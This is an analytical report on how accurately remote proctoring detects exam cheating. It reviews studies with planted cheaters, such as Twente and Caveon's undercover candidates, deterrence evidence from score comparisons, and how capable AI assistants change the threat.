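# Limits of remote proctoring in high-stakes exams when candidates have capable AI assistants

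## How remote proctoring works and how its accuracy is measured

Remote proctoring means supervising an exam that a candidate sits away from a test centre, usually at home. The candidate's own computer supplies the camera, microphone and screen, and a person, an algorithm or both monitor the session for signs of cheating. The exam body or its contractor controls the room and equipment in a test centre, but not in a candidate's home. This difference matters most for high-stakes exams, which decide admission, a licence, a qualification or a visa.

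*E-proctoring in theory and practice* (Giller, 2021), a review for Ireland's higher-education quality agency, traces online supervision by human proctors to the company Kryterion in 2006. Remote proctoring became common in the spring of 2020, when campuses and test centres closed. On 23 March ETS, the American non-profit that runs the TOEFL English test and the GRE for graduate admission, announced home versions of both for nine countries and regions. Ten days later, according to ETS's *Now Available Worldwide* (2020), candidates could take them wherever the computer versions were normally offered, except in mainland China and Iran. In May ETS (2020) added the Praxis tests for future teachers. On 7 April EDUCAUSE (2020), an association for university technology staff, polled 312 institutions, nearly all of them American; 54% were already using remote proctoring and another 23% were planning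 or considering it. Candidates also took bar exams, the American law-school admission test (LSAT) and exams run by the accountancy body ACCA at home during the pandemic.

### From identity check to decision

A candidate taking the TOEFL at home starts the identity check at least 48 hours before the test. ETS's *TOEFL iBT® Frequently Asked Questions* says that the candidate photographs an identity document with a phone app, holds the phone against the document so that the app can read its chip, and takes a selfie with a neutral face. On the day of the test, the candidate enters a virtual waiting room and connects a phone as a second camera, and a proctor confirms that the face on the screen matches the identity on file. For the room scan, the candidate films every wall and corner, the desk and the space under it. The candidate then puts the phone on a stand about an arm's length to the side,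 where it can film the screen, the keyboard, both hands and the side of the face. Candidates must remove headphones and watches and keep their ears visible, and ETS warns that eyeglasses will be checked carefully.

Other exam bodies ask for less. The American Board of Dermatology's *How does online proctoring for the CORE Exam work?* lists a headshot, a picture of an identity card and four photographs of the room, after which a proctor watches by webcam and microphone. The second camera in the TOEFL procedure addresses a weakness of single laptop cameras. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues report that University of Twente staff who reviewed recordings from such cameras could see nothing below the candidate's chest and found many room scans too blurry or incomplete to be useful. But extra cameras cost candidates money and use more bandwidth,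 a burden that Hao and Fauss (2024), both of ETS, consider more than negligible in *Test Security in Remote Testing Age*.

During the exam, a lockdown browser tries to stop the computer from running or showing anything else. It can block the internet, copying and pasting, and other applications. It does not control anything outside that computer, so it cannot stop a candidate from opening a book, using another device or calling someone. Giller adds that people with enough technical knowledge can get round most lockdown browsers.

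During the exam, the system records the candidate, and software or a proctor flags whatever looks suspicious. A flag is not a finding of cheating. In the system of ProctorU, one of the largest proctoring firms, a candidate who looks off the screen for four seconds more than twice in a minute sets off an alert. Proctorio, a fully automated rival, gives each session a suspicion level from 0 to 100. The institution chooses how much weight to give to copying and pasting, sound, head and eye movement, a second face or leaving the room, and the default settings class a level of 60 or more as high. Bergmans and colleagues explain that the institution can change these settings even after the exam, which changes the levels, so a level of 60 does not mean a 60% chance that the candidate cheated.

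Someone then has to review the marked incidents. *Proctoring to improve teaching practice*, by Brouwer, Heck and Smit, describes home exams at the University of Amsterdam, some years before the pandemic, in which a live proctor marked incidents and the lecturer decided whether each one was fraud. An incident could be an odd movement or a brief interruption in the internet connection, and none turned out to be cheating. The lecturers had to watch every video fragment to find out what the proctor had meant. After such a review, the exam body releases the score, cancels it, or withholds it while it investigates.

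### Live, recorded and automated proctoring

In live proctoring, a person watches while the candidate works. It is the form closest to an exam hall, and the only one in which a human can step in, ask to see the desk again or end the session. It is also the most expensive, and candidates have to take the exam at a scheduled time. Giller found that one proctor may watch 16 to 32 candidates at a time, depending on the provider, so the proctor may not be looking at a particular candidate at any given moment.

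In recorded review, proctors watch the session afterwards, often at three to twenty times normal speed. In fully automated flagging, software screens the sessions first and gives the institution a ranked list, which it may or may not open. ProctorU stopped offering fully automated flagging in May 2021. According to its parent company's announcement, Meazure Learning's *ProctorU to Discontinue Exam Integrity Services That Rely Exclusively on AI* (2021), schools and testing authorities reviewed only about 11% of the sessions that the software had flagged, and an audit at the University of Iowa found a rate of 14%. If reviewers pick sessions at random, a review rate of 11% can lead to findings against at most about one cheater in nine, however accurate the software is.

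The same announcement quotes guidance from two testing-industry associations that recorded review "should not be used for programs requiring high levels of security". Duolingo, whose English test many universities accept for admission, disagrees. A trained proctor reviews each of its recordings individually, using AI flags as a guide, and can pause or slow the video, which a live proctor cannot do. Each company recommends the method it sells. A live proctor can interrupt a theft of questions in progress, and a later reviewer can watch a moment again, but these advantages don't show which method catches more cheaters. There is less dispute about using software alone. Hao and Fauss, who work on automated detection themselves, do not expect it to replace human proctors in high-stakes exams in the near future.

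Some advice from before the pandemic was stricter than any of this. Giller reproduces a 2016 Dutch model by Sietses that bases the form of supervision on the exam's stakes and how easy it is to cheat. Sietses recommends an ordinary exam hall for written exams for entry to professions such as law or medicine, but in 2020 many of those exams could not be held in one.

### What an exam body has to stop

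ETS names three lasting threats to an exam: impersonation, content theft and unauthorized assistance. The last is worth dividing into outside help and forbidden materials, because a camera is more likely to detect one than the other.

Proxy test-taking, in which someone else sits or answers the exam for the registered candidate, is in principle the most visible form of cheating, because the face at the desk has to match the identity document. That match has to hold for the whole session, not only at check-in. If the registered candidate sits in front of the camera while somebody else answers, the face check still succeeds. Times Higher Education's *Remote English language testing ‘not yet fit for purpose’* reports that Cambridge English, which runs a competing test, has also warned of deepfakes and hidden connected devices.

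A proctor can see forbidden materials if they are in the camera's frame, and can see or hear a helper who is in the room. A helper somewhere else never appears on camera, so the proctor can only go by signs such as eye movements or an unnatural typing rhythm. Hao and Fauss therefore look to the log of keystrokes and clicks as a second kind of evidence, for instance to detect that someone is controlling the computer remotely.

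Content theft means copying exam questions so that later candidates can see them in advance. A camera may catch a candidate photographing the screen, but it cannot catch one who memorises the questions. Later candidates who have seen the questions are even harder to catch, because they look only at the screen and answer from memory. The test-security firm Caveon calls this kind of cheating "impossible to detect" for proctors.

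### The measures of accuracy

A candidate either cheats or does not, and the system either flags the session or does not, so there are four possible outcomes for each session. The counts below are hypothetical and assume an exam with 1,000 candidates.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Honest | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cheaters the system flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest candidates it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all candidates who cheat, 10% in this example. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged candidates who did cheat, here 60 of 105, or about 57%.

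Sensitivity (*s*) and the false-positive rate (*f*) describe the detector, but positive predictive value also depends on the base rate of cheating (*b*). It equals *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), so a flag from the same detector is less likely to be correct when fewer candidates cheat.

Hao and Fauss explain that a detector normally produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score becomes a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate, because the system flags more cheaters and more honest candidates. A claim that a system "catches 95% of cheaters" therefore means little unless we also know how many honest candidates it flags at the same threshold.

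### Why an exam body's own records cannot show missed cheating

An exam body sees only the bottom row of that table, which shows 105 sessions with a flag and 895 without. The 895 include the 40 cheaters whom the system missed. Their scores count as valid, and nothing in the records separates them from the 855 honest candidates. Suppose the exam body investigates and confirms 60 cases. Sensitivity is 60% if 40 other cheaters went undetected and 10% if 540 did, but the records would look the same either way. For the same reason, a rise in confirmed cases may mean more cheating or better detection.

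Even for flagged sessions, it isn't certain who cheated, because human reviewers can be wrong too. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) tested this at Duolingo in *When Machines Mislead*. The company's software looks for copy-typing, which means transcribing existing text instead of composing it. At the relevant setting, it wrongly flags about 1% of candidates who aren't copy-typing. The researchers added fake copy-typing flags to 170 sessions that had already passed security review, and mixed them into the proctors' normal work without telling them. Proctors rejected only 50% of the fake flags. The company then told proctors to uphold a flag only if the video itself showed suspicious behaviour, and they rejected 71% in a second round with 170 other sessions.

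If real false alarms resemble the planted ones, the software would flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 honest candidates, and proctors would uphold between 290 and 500 of those flags. Real false alarms may well look more suspicious on video than fake flags on randomly chosen sessions, which would raise the number upheld. Proctors also rejected a smaller share of the fake flags on Chinese candidates than on Western ones: 18% versus 68% in the first round, and 71% versus 87% in the second. The groups were small, with between 17 and 30 people each.

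Over the same period, the share of genuine flags that proctors rejected rose from 9% to 13%. Belzak and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra rejections cleared honest candidates or let cheaters go, because nobody knows which of the flagged candidates had cheated. They suggest using simulated or confirmed cases of misconduct to solve this problem. A planted cheater, someone whom researchers or an exam body ask to break the rules, provides such a case because the true answer is known in advance. In the Twente experiment, the software flagged none of the six planted cheaters.

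Surveys also avoid relying on the records, but they can estimate only the base rate of cheating. *How Common is Cheating in Online Exams and did it Increase* (Newton and Essex, 2023) pooled 19 studies with 4,672 university students, of whom 44.7% admitted to cheating in online exams. The true share is probably higher, because people have reason to hide misconduct and nearly all the samples consisted of volunteers. But the figure counts students who had cheated at least once in university exams, supervised or not, so it doesn't estimate how many candidates cheat in one sitting of a licensing exam. No good estimate of that exists for most licensing exams.

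### What a capable AI assistant changes

Outside help used to require either an accomplice who knew the subject and would take the risk, or enough time to search, and exam bodies could limit both. Giller cites a meta-analysis of 49 studies in which test-takers scored higher without a proctor, but the advantage almost disappeared where the test had strict time limits, questions that a web search could not answer and a lockdown browser. An AI assistant, meaning a general-purpose AI model on a computer, phone or wearable, defeats the first two of these defences. It can answer a question that appears nowhere on the web, within seconds and for little or no money, and well enough to pass many of the exams in question. It also replaces the accomplice, who might have refused, or been seen or overheard. In the table, easier access to help can add people to the row of cheaters, and help that leaves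 fewer traces can move people along that row from flagged to not flagged. These effects can offset each other in the number of flags, so an exam body that catches as many cheaters as it did five years ago cannot conclude that cheating has held steady.

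## Two tests with planted cheaters: Twente and Caveon

Few researchers have used planted cheaters to test remote proctoring. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), a review of AI in testing, notes that there is little peer-reviewed evidence on how well remote proctoring detects cheating. Two tests come closest to measuring this. The University of Twente in the Netherlands published every student's scores but planted only six cheaters. Caveon sent undercover candidates into more than 100 real exam sittings, but its *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026) gives percentages without the underlying counts.

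### The Twente experiment

The pandemic stopped group teaching on the Twente campus from mid-March to the end of August 2020. The university decided early on not to rely on online proctoring, which its computer science students overwhelmingly opposed. To find out how well proctoring worked, Bergmans and colleagues invited all 720 bachelor's students in computer science to sit an exam under Proctorio, and accepted all 30 volunteers. The university paid them as teaching assistants. The exam imitated one from a first-year course they had all taken, and their results did not count.

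The researchers asked six students to cheat without getting caught. Some of the six had volunteered, and the researchers picked the rest at random. They asked another five to act nervous by moving, looking around or muttering more than usual, to see whether this produced false flags. The other 19 were controls who behaved as they would in a real exam, so 24 students were honest.

The cheaters chose their own methods, knew who the other cheaters were and could plan together. The researchers asked them to focus on technical methods, because an earlier informal trial had suggested that Proctorio could hardly ever detect simple ones such as cheat sheets. The exam software ran at its strictest setting, which filled the screen and blocked other tabs and applications. Five of the six hid other programs from the monitoring or kept an audio call open to a helper. The sixth used paper notes and a phone.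 He looked up answers on the phone and sent a picture to a friend.

Proctorio's suspicion level depends on both the weighted measures and a count of "abnormalities", ways a student differs from the group average. By default, a level up to 35 is low and 60 or more is high. Some of the cheaters' methods produced an odd screen resolution, which Proctorio marked as an abnormality, but it marked many honest students for the same thing.

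Six staff members then reviewed the recordings, one reviewer per student, without knowing the students' roles. They could see Proctorio's findings, though, and how closely they looked depended on these. If the level was above 30, they were to review the whole recording. Between 21 and 30 they checked only the moments Proctorio had highlighted, and at 20 or below they made a spot check.

### What the software and the reviewers caught

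With its default settings, Proctorio rated none of the six cheaters or 24 honest students as highly suspicious. The reviewers caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one honest student, one of the five acting nervous.

Under the default settings, the highest level was 51, and it belonged to an honest student. Nobody reached 60, so the software flagged none of the honest students and none of the cheaters. *Computer Testing, Formative or Summative, and Proctoring*, a paper on a Dutch medical exam, cites the experiment as showing "good specificity", which means a low false-positive rate, but software that never flagged anyone would have had the same rate.

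Bergmans and colleagues then tried to improve the settings, using their knowledge of who had cheated. One new profile gave more weight to sound, and another to keystrokes and copying. With each profile, three of the six cheaters reached 60 in at least one attempt at the exam, but so did three of the 24 honest students. If 10% of candidates cheated, only about 31% of flags would be correct at those rates. The real figure would probably be lower, because the researchers had fitted the settings to these cheaters.

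The researchers also tried a rule from Eindhoven University of Technology, under which staff review the 20% of students with the highest suspicion levels. One cheater fell into that group under the default settings. For each of the others, the researchers looked for any combination of settings that would put that student in the top 20%, and for three of them they found none. Proctorio's scoring could not separate these three from the honest students, so a lower threshold would not have solved the problem. The other two cheaters rose into the top 20% under adjusted settings, but the reviewers had watched both and cleared them.

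The reviewers' result depended partly on the software. Three of the cheaters had levels below 30, so nobody was due to review their recordings in full. The cheater the reviewers caught had the highest level of the six, and Proctorio had locked that student out several times when the student tried to switch screens. The reviewers found whole recordings so boring that all of them changed to clicking through the highlighted incidents. This saves time, but a reviewer who does it is likely to miss much of what the software misses.

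### How much a sample of six can show

If a system detects each cheater independently with probability *s*, its true sensitivity, it misses all six cheaters with probability (1 − *s*)⁶. When *s* is 20%, that probability is about 26%, so missing all six would not be unusual. When *s* is 46%, it is only 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval. The Twente result is therefore compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 0 to about 46%. The same method gives intervals for the other results.

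| Result | Observed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaters flagged by the software | 0 of 6 | 0–46% |
| Cheaters caught by reviewers | 1 of 6 | 0.4–64% |
| Honest students flagged by the software | 0 of 24 | 0–14% |
| Honest students suspected by reviewers | 1 of 24 | 0.1–21% |

Bergmans and colleagues put Proctorio's sensitivity "at very close to zero", but six cheaters are too few to establish that. Six are enough to rule out that Proctorio is good at detecting this kind of cheating, because a system that caught 70% of such cheaters would miss all six less than once in a thousand experiments.

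The result for honest students is just as uncertain. The experiment can't exclude a false-positive rate of 14%, which would mean 1,400 wrongly flagged people in an exam with 10,000 honest candidates.

The intervals also assume that the six cheaters were independent, but they had planned together and mostly chose similar methods. If the software could not detect one method, it would miss everyone who used it, so the six provide less evidence than six unconnected cheaters would. An exam body would need about 72 planted cheaters, with none of them caught, to show that sensitivity was below 5%, and about 100 to measure a sensitivity near 50% to within ten percentage points.

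### Objections and Proctorio's reply

The fullest criticism of the experiment is in *Interview with an Essay Mill Founder*, an issue of The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter about academic cheating. It points out, as the researchers had, that the students had nothing to lose. A real cheater may be more nervous and therefore easier to spot. This is plausible, but nervousness is a poor sign of cheating, and the one student the reviewers wrongly suspected was only pretending to be nervous.

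The students' technical skill is a more serious objection. According to The Cheat Sheet, at least four of the six cheaters used a technique that proctoring companies already knew they could hardly detect, and probably few ordinary students could have managed it. The experiment can't show what share of ordinary cheaters Proctorio would have caught. But technical skill matters less once someone sells a finished tool, and *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025) notes that developers have built AI tools specifically for cheating in online exams. The student with the phone and paper notes needed no special skill, and neither Proctorio nor the reviewer caught him.

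The mix of cheating methods was also unrealistic. The researchers steered the students away from simple methods because those were too hard to detect, and the students skipped the most blatant ones, such as sitting together, because those were too easy.

Finally, the experiment tested only one product, the version of Proctorio available at the time, which relied on automated flagging. The Cheat Sheet calls automated flagging the most basic kind of remote proctoring and reports that Proctorio has since improved its system. Bergmans and colleagues considered Proctorio representative of the best tools then available. They expected a live proctor to catch casual cheating and miss technical cheating in much the same way, but they did not test one.

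In response, Proctorio spokesperson David Lux referred the technology news site Motherboard to three other studies with larger samples from several disciplines. Motherboard found that none was a controlled experiment. The studies used surveys or statistical models to estimate how common cheating was and what students thought of proctoring, so they could not show how many cheaters the software catches. Lux pointed to real weaknesses in the Twente study but did not offer a better measurement.

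Bergmans and colleagues compare online proctoring to a placebo, which has some effect "not because it works but because people believe that it works". Most of their participants still thought afterwards that Proctorio would prevent cheating. An experiment with instructed cheaters can show only what happens to candidates who are not deterred, not whether that belief keeps real candidates honest.

### Caveon's undercover candidates

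Organisations that run certification and licensing exams hire Caveon to test their security. A trained "secret shopper" books a real sitting, poses as an ordinary candidate and works through a script of violations, such as reading notes, using a phone or leaving the camera's view. The shopper records whether the proctor notices and how the proctor responds.

This design avoids some of the problems at Twente. The exams are real, the proctors are doing their normal work, and the violations need no technical skill. The design also includes test centres, so home exams can be compared with them. But the testers still risk nothing if a proctor catches them.

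In results Caveon announced in March 2026, proctors missed more than 90% of scripted violations, both at home and in test centres. When they did notice one, they usually gave a verbal warning and let the exam continue.

| | Test centre | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 97% carried notes or other banned items through check-in; everyone who brought them in used them without being stopped | 91% kept notes within reach and used them unnoticed |
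| Phone within reach | 52% got at least one into the exam room | All |
| Photographs of questions | 85% of those with a phone took them; 18% were caught, always afterwards | Just over half used the phone; 96% of those took photographs undetected |
| Another person in the room | No figure | 60% finished the exam with someone else present |
| Leaving the camera's view | No figure | 31% took an unauthorised break and returned unchallenged |

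The notes figures give little reason to prefer either setting, and the phone figures make test centres look only slightly better. In test centres, 52% of testers brought in a phone and 85% of those photographed questions, or about 44% of all testers. At home, just over half used a phone and 96% of those photographed questions undetected, or about half of all testers.

But the totals mix up what the proctors prevented with what the testers chose to do. Every tester at home had a phone, and nearly half didn't use it. On these figures, a candidate who had decided to use one would have gone undetected about 96% of the time. In a test centre, the same candidate would first have to get the phone into the room, which 52% managed, and then avoid getting caught, which about 82% managed, for a combined success rate of roughly 43%. This assumes that all the centre testers tried to bring in a phone,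 which Caveon does not say. If some didn't try, the success rate in centres would be higher.

*Why Exam Security has Outgrown Traditional Proctoring* (2025), by Caveon's founder and chief executive David Foster, argues that returning to test centres would not solve the problem, because watching candidates fails wherever they sit the exam. Caveon's phone figures only partly support this. The centres did badly, but they can stop phones by searching candidates at the door, and there is no equivalent for a candidate's home.

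### Why a photograph matters more now

Photographing an exam question used to be mainly a way to steal content, and it did little for the candidate unless a knowledgeable friend was ready to reply. An AI assistant can now read the photograph and return an answer during the exam. Han (2026) reports in *From metal detectors to eyeglass checks, US exams confront AI cheating* that a candidate in South Korea's tax accountant exam admitted to cheating with a miniature camera, AI and a smartphone. Photographing questions, which Caveon's testers usually did without being caught, is therefore also the first step in getting outside help.

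A webcam can easily miss that step. In *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, reviewers watched recordings of 74 people who took a proctored intelligence test at home and found three clear cheaters. One had photographed the screen with a phone that was visible only when it briefly rose above the edge of the desk. None of these cheaters were planted, so we can't know how many others used a phone that stayed out of view.

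Still, the 96% figure does not apply directly to AI assistance. A thief needs to photograph each question only once, and may want only a few. Someone who wants help throughout the exam has to photograph question after question and read the replies, and each use gives the proctor another chance to notice. If the proctor had an independent 2% chance of noticing each use, the chance of noticing at least one of 50 uses would be about 64%. Caveon gives no figure per use. But a proctor who noticed might only issue a warning, and a wearable device could remove the need to look down at a phone.

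### Gaps in Caveon's evidence

Caveon does not say how many of its sittings took place at home, how many violations the testers attempted or how it chose them. If about 50 sittings were at home and 50 in test centres, each group would include about 26 phone users. The difference between 4% and 18% caught would then be one person versus four or five, which could easily be chance. The clients who pay for such a test may also have had more reason than most to worry about their security, or may take it more seriously.

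The main figure also has two definitions. The press release says that testers completed more than 90% of the tasks "with no detection". David Foster describes the same share as undetected "or were merely warned", a much looser standard. *When the Secret Shopper Sits for the Exam*, an article by Alison Foster, Caveon's head of marketing, lists nine violations by one tester in a remote exam. The proctor noticed two, the tester's absence from the room and another person's arrival, and responded with warnings. The tester completed all nine, so all of them count under David Foster's definition, but only seven, or 78%, went undetected. The 60% who finished an exam with someone else in the room may likewise include some whose companion the proctor saw.

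The study's dates and locations are also unclear. The press release says the study was recently completed in the United States. Kim's *Caveon Secret Shopping Data Release* gives the same percentages but says they come from sittings in several countries and that Caveon presented them at a conference in 2024. David Foster describes them as data from 2024–25. If Kim is right, the figures describe proctoring at least two years before the announcement.

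Caveon has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a rival to conventional proctoring. Its product, Observer, calculates a risk score during the exam and brings in a human only when the score passes a threshold. In its press release, Caveon presents the failure of proctors as a reason to change to this approach, but gives no detection rate for Observer. Kim concedes that Observer has the same gaps as traditional proctoring, and argues that Caveon's exam designs close them.

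Despite these problems, it seems safe to conclude that proctors in these exams often missed simple violations. Caveon's clients received their own results, and the company would have struggled to tell them that its testers had used phones unnoticed if the clients' proctor logs showed otherwise. The exact percentages, and especially the differences between home and test centre, need much more caution.

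### Other planted cheaters, and the missing test of AI assistance

The best independent evidence on an approach like Observer's comes from mock exams in a supervised hall. *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education* covers exams held in January 2019 and January 2020 with 733 students, 66 of them planted cheaters. During the exam, 27 of the cheaters received a note with answers. The other 39 had seen eight of the 20 questions the day before, in what they believed was a study of learning strategies. The researchers analysed only how long students spent on questions and how they changed their answers, not what they looked like while working. Their combined rule caught 28 of the 66 cheaters (42%) and wrongly flagged seven of the 667 honest students (1%).

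With this many cheaters, the 95% interval for sensitivity is roughly 30% to 55%, far narrower than at Twente. If 10% of candidates cheated, about 82% of flags would be correct. These rates somewhat overstate the rule's accuracy, because the researchers measured them on the same students whose data they used to build it.

The method also detected only some kinds of cheating. Unusual response times exposed students who had seen questions in advance, but not those who received a note. Frequent changes of answer exposed students whose note contained every correct answer, but no measure worked well when the note came from an ordinary student and included mistakes. Much of the evidence against students with the fully correct note came from wrong answers they corrected after it arrived, ten minutes into the exam. A candidate who used an AI assistant from the first question might never make such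 corrections.

*A Visual Analytics Approach to Facilitate the Proctoring of Online Exams* (2021) comes closer to ordinary home cheating than the Twente test, where the instructions pushed the cheaters towards technical methods. The researchers had 24 participants take two sets of programming questions at home, cheat on one of them using at least three methods, and then report exactly where and how they had cheated. This produced 239 labelled cases of cheating. In 189 of them, the participants used something away from the exam computer's screen, such as paper or a phone, and in the other 50 they used the computer itself. These proportions are partly a result of the study's design, because the researchers had sent everyone a cheat sheet beforehand.

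None of these experiments tested AI assistance, but Duolingo included it when it hired former spies to attack its English test. They spent months trying dozens of strategies, including false identity documents, deepfakes, identical twins and help from ChatGPT. They could take the test as often as they liked, and the company's security team did not know which sessions were theirs. Duolingo reports that its defences stopped every attack, but does not give the number of attempts or a separate result for AI. Like Caveon, it has a product to sell, and the two companies' tests support opposite conclusions about remote exams.

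No published experiment appears to report counts for planted cheaters who used an AI assistant during a live, remotely proctored exam. In the closest recent work, *A machine learning assistant for detecting fraudulent activities* (2025), Ortin and colleagues staged the use of AI tools, web browsing and messaging on students' screens, and trained software to recognise these activities from sequences of three screenshots. The software classified about 95% of the sequences correctly. That figure is per sequence, not per candidate, and it combines AI use with the other forbidden activities. The software also analyses only the exam computer's screen, so it could not detect the use of a phone beside the keyboard.

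In *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*, Akçapınar (2026) labelled 23 of 52 programming students in Türkiye as at high risk of cheating with AI because their exam logs showed copying, right-clicks or a switch away from the exam window. Nobody established whether any of the 23 had used AI. His model predicted correctly which group a student was in for 73% of the 52 students, whereas assuming that nobody was at high risk would have been right for 56%.

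## Whether being watched deters cheating: exam scores and surveys

Remote proctoring could protect an exam without catching anyone, because some candidates won't try to cheat if they expect a proctor or the software to notice. Bergmans and colleagues were referring to this deterrent effect when they compared proctoring to a placebo, but experiments with planted cheaters can't measure its size.

Suppose a candidate expects to gain *G* by cheating, spends *c* in effort and money on it, and would lose *L* if caught, including the gain itself. A candidate who weighs only these things will cheat when *G* − *c* > *pL*, where *p* is the candidate's own estimate of the chance of getting caught. The system's true sensitivity affects this decision only by influencing *p*. A detector can therefore deter only candidates who believe it might catch them, whether or not it works well.

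Deterrence also makes a flag less likely to be correct, because fewer candidates cheat. If monitoring deterred half of the cheaters in the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 57% to about 39%.

Nobody can observe cheating that didn't happen, so researchers have mostly looked for its effect on scores.

### The Miami University comparisons

*Examining the Effect of Proctoring on Online Test Scores* (Alessio, Malay and colleagues, 2017) compared 147 students in nine sections of an online medical terminology course at Miami University in Ohio. The tests were multiple-choice and closed-book. Some sections used video proctoring for at least one test, and others never did.

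| | Tests | Average score | Share of allotted time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proctoring | 471 | 89.4% | 41.2% |
| Lockdown browser only | 40 | 93.2% | 40.0% |
| Video proctoring | 125 | 74.3% | 20.4% |

Scores adjusted for test difficulty and length were 17.2 points lower under video proctoring (95% interval roughly 15 to 20 points). In unproctored sections, 63% of students earned an A, compared with 17% in proctored sections. The lockdown browser alone did not lower scores, which suggests that the camera did. But only one section of 20 students used the browser alone, so its high scores may have been due more to the instructor.

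Alessio and colleagues think that unproctored students probably looked up answers, though they acknowledge that their study "did not assess cheating behavior". Students were not randomly assigned to sections, so some of the gap could reflect differences between classes. Those differences can't explain all of it, because the gap also appeared when the same students took some tests with a camera and some without. Fifteen of 80 students dropped out of the sections with proctored tests, compared with seven of 100 in the others. If the weaker students left, the true gap was larger than the measured one.

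The difference in time is hard to interpret. Students who don't search for answers finish sooner, but students who are nervous about being recorded might also hurry to get the exam over with.

The same team then ran a better-controlled study with 97 students on the same course (Alessio, Malay and colleagues, 2018, *Interaction of Proctoring and Student Major on Online Test Performance*). They assigned each section an order of proctored and unproctored quizzes, so every student took two of the four quizzes with video proctoring. Students could not be sure whether a quiz would be proctored until it began. Proctoring made no statistically significant difference to scores on the first two quizzes. On the last two, which covered harder material, unproctored students scored about 7 and 9 points higher.

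The gap was about half as large under the better design, and it appeared only on the harder quizzes. We would expect this if cheating caused the gap, since looking up answers helps little on a quiz that most students find easy. But anxiety may also lower scores more when the questions are hard.

### Anxiety as a rival explanation

In *Do Human Proctors and Anxiety Affect Exam Scores in Open-book Online Exams?*, Sarmiento Barbieri, Chiang and Vázquez (2024) tried to separate the two with a field experiment in spring 2023 on 567 economics students at a public university in Illinois. Each student took three midterms on a laptop, including one, chosen at random, in a classroom with a human proctor. Students were allowed to use their notes and textbook but not to collaborate. They also filled in a questionnaire that scored their test anxiety from 1 to 5.

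Scores were 7.8% lower on average with a proctor in the room. Each additional point of anxiety was associated with a further drop of about 2.7%, and students with high anxiety accounted for most of this pattern. This suggests that a good part of the proctoring effect comes from stress rather than from less cheating. But anxious students may also be more tempted to cheat unsupervised because they expect to do badly, so their scores would fall more under supervision. The pattern also appeared only among men, which a general effect of anxiety doesn't explain.

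The evidence on webcams is mixed too. In a study of 631 students, Woldeab and Brothen (2019) found that those with high test anxiety tended to score lower, especially under online proctoring. *Changes in Academic Performance after Transitioning to Remote Proctoring* examined pharmacy students who moved from in-person to remote proctoring. Scores fell in one year group and rose in the other, and anxious students fared no differently from the rest.

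Supervision does not always lower scores. *Examining the Examiners* (2021), a study of students' views on proctoring, describes an experiment in which webcam monitoring made no significant difference to scores, although unmonitored students took longer and saw more opportunity to cheat. OISE, the University of Toronto's education institute, reports four randomised field studies of over 700 students, in which those trusted to sit an exam unsupervised cheated less. Trust may work among students who know their teachers, but a licensing body usually has no such relationship with its candidates.

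On balance, the evidence favours some deterrence, though an unknown part of the gap in the better Miami study may be anxiety.

### Online proctoring compared with exam halls

For most exam bodies, the alternative to remote proctoring is a supervised exam hall. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19* compares the two using grades from 13 courses in a Dutch economics programme between 2015 and 2021. When the campus closed in March 2020, the exams moved online, where live proctors watched the candidates and required a room scan.

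The method assumes that cheating weakens the link between students' grades and their ability, because a copied answer reflects somebody else's ability. For each course and year, the researcher fitted a regression that predicted grades from earlier academic performance, gender, age and tutorial group. If cheating had spread, these characteristics should have predicted grades less well.

Each extra point in earlier grades was associated with an extra 0.77 of a point in the new course, both in exam halls and online. But the share of the variation in grades that the model explained (R²) fell from 0.277 in halls to 0.228 online. The change was highly significant in four courses. In one of these, a mathematics course, average grades also fell, which suggests stress or technical trouble more than successful cheating.

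A second test looked for students who did suspiciously well online. The researcher ranked students by how far they had exceeded their earlier grades, once for an online exam and once for an exam in a hall, and combined the two ranks into a score:

score = (online rank)² + (1 − hall rank)²

Ranks run from 0 to 1, so a student at the 90th percentile online and the 10th percentile in the hall scores 1.62 out of 2. If many students had cheated online, high scores should have become more common. The distribution of scores did not differ significantly from earlier years in any of 12 comparisons.

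The researcher concludes there is no convincing evidence of more cheating online than in halls. That conclusion is fair, but the tests could miss a good deal of cheating. Suppose grades have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the Dutch ten-point scale, and 5% of students, regardless of ability, each gain two points by cheating. R² would then fall only from 0.277 to about 0.26, less than it actually fell. The search for suspicious scores also covered only the first months of online exams, and two of the four courses with a highly significant change moved online after that.

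Remote and on-site candidates scored similarly on two medical exams. *Remote versus on-site proctored exam* found no difference between 472 remote and 121 on-site candidates for a postgraduate programme in general practice. In *Effect of Remote Proctoring of the Orthopaedic In-training Examination on Scores*, 2,571 trainee surgeons with remote proctoring averaged 162.2 correct answers out of 267, and 1,834 with in-person proctoring averaged 163.0. The 95% interval for the difference excludes a remote advantage of more than about half a question. If the groups were otherwise alike, this rules out the possibility that 5% of remote trainees each gained 20 correct answers by cheating, but not that 2% did.

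Equal scores show at most that cheating had a similar effect in both settings, not that there was little cheating. Caveon's testers got away with most violations in both settings.

### What students admit and what proctors confirm

In the review by Newton and Essex, 29.9% of students surveyed before the pandemic admitted to cheating in an online exam, compared with 54.7% of those surveyed during it. The first figure pools 2,107 answers and the second 2,779.

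Nearly all the earlier samples came from the United States, and most were of business students, whereas the later samples covered more countries and subjects. One study avoided this problem by asking the same students about both periods, and the share who said they had cheated at least once rose from 28.4% to 58.4%. But students took many more online exams during the pandemic and had more chances to cheat, so the rise doesn't show that cheating in each exam became twice as common.

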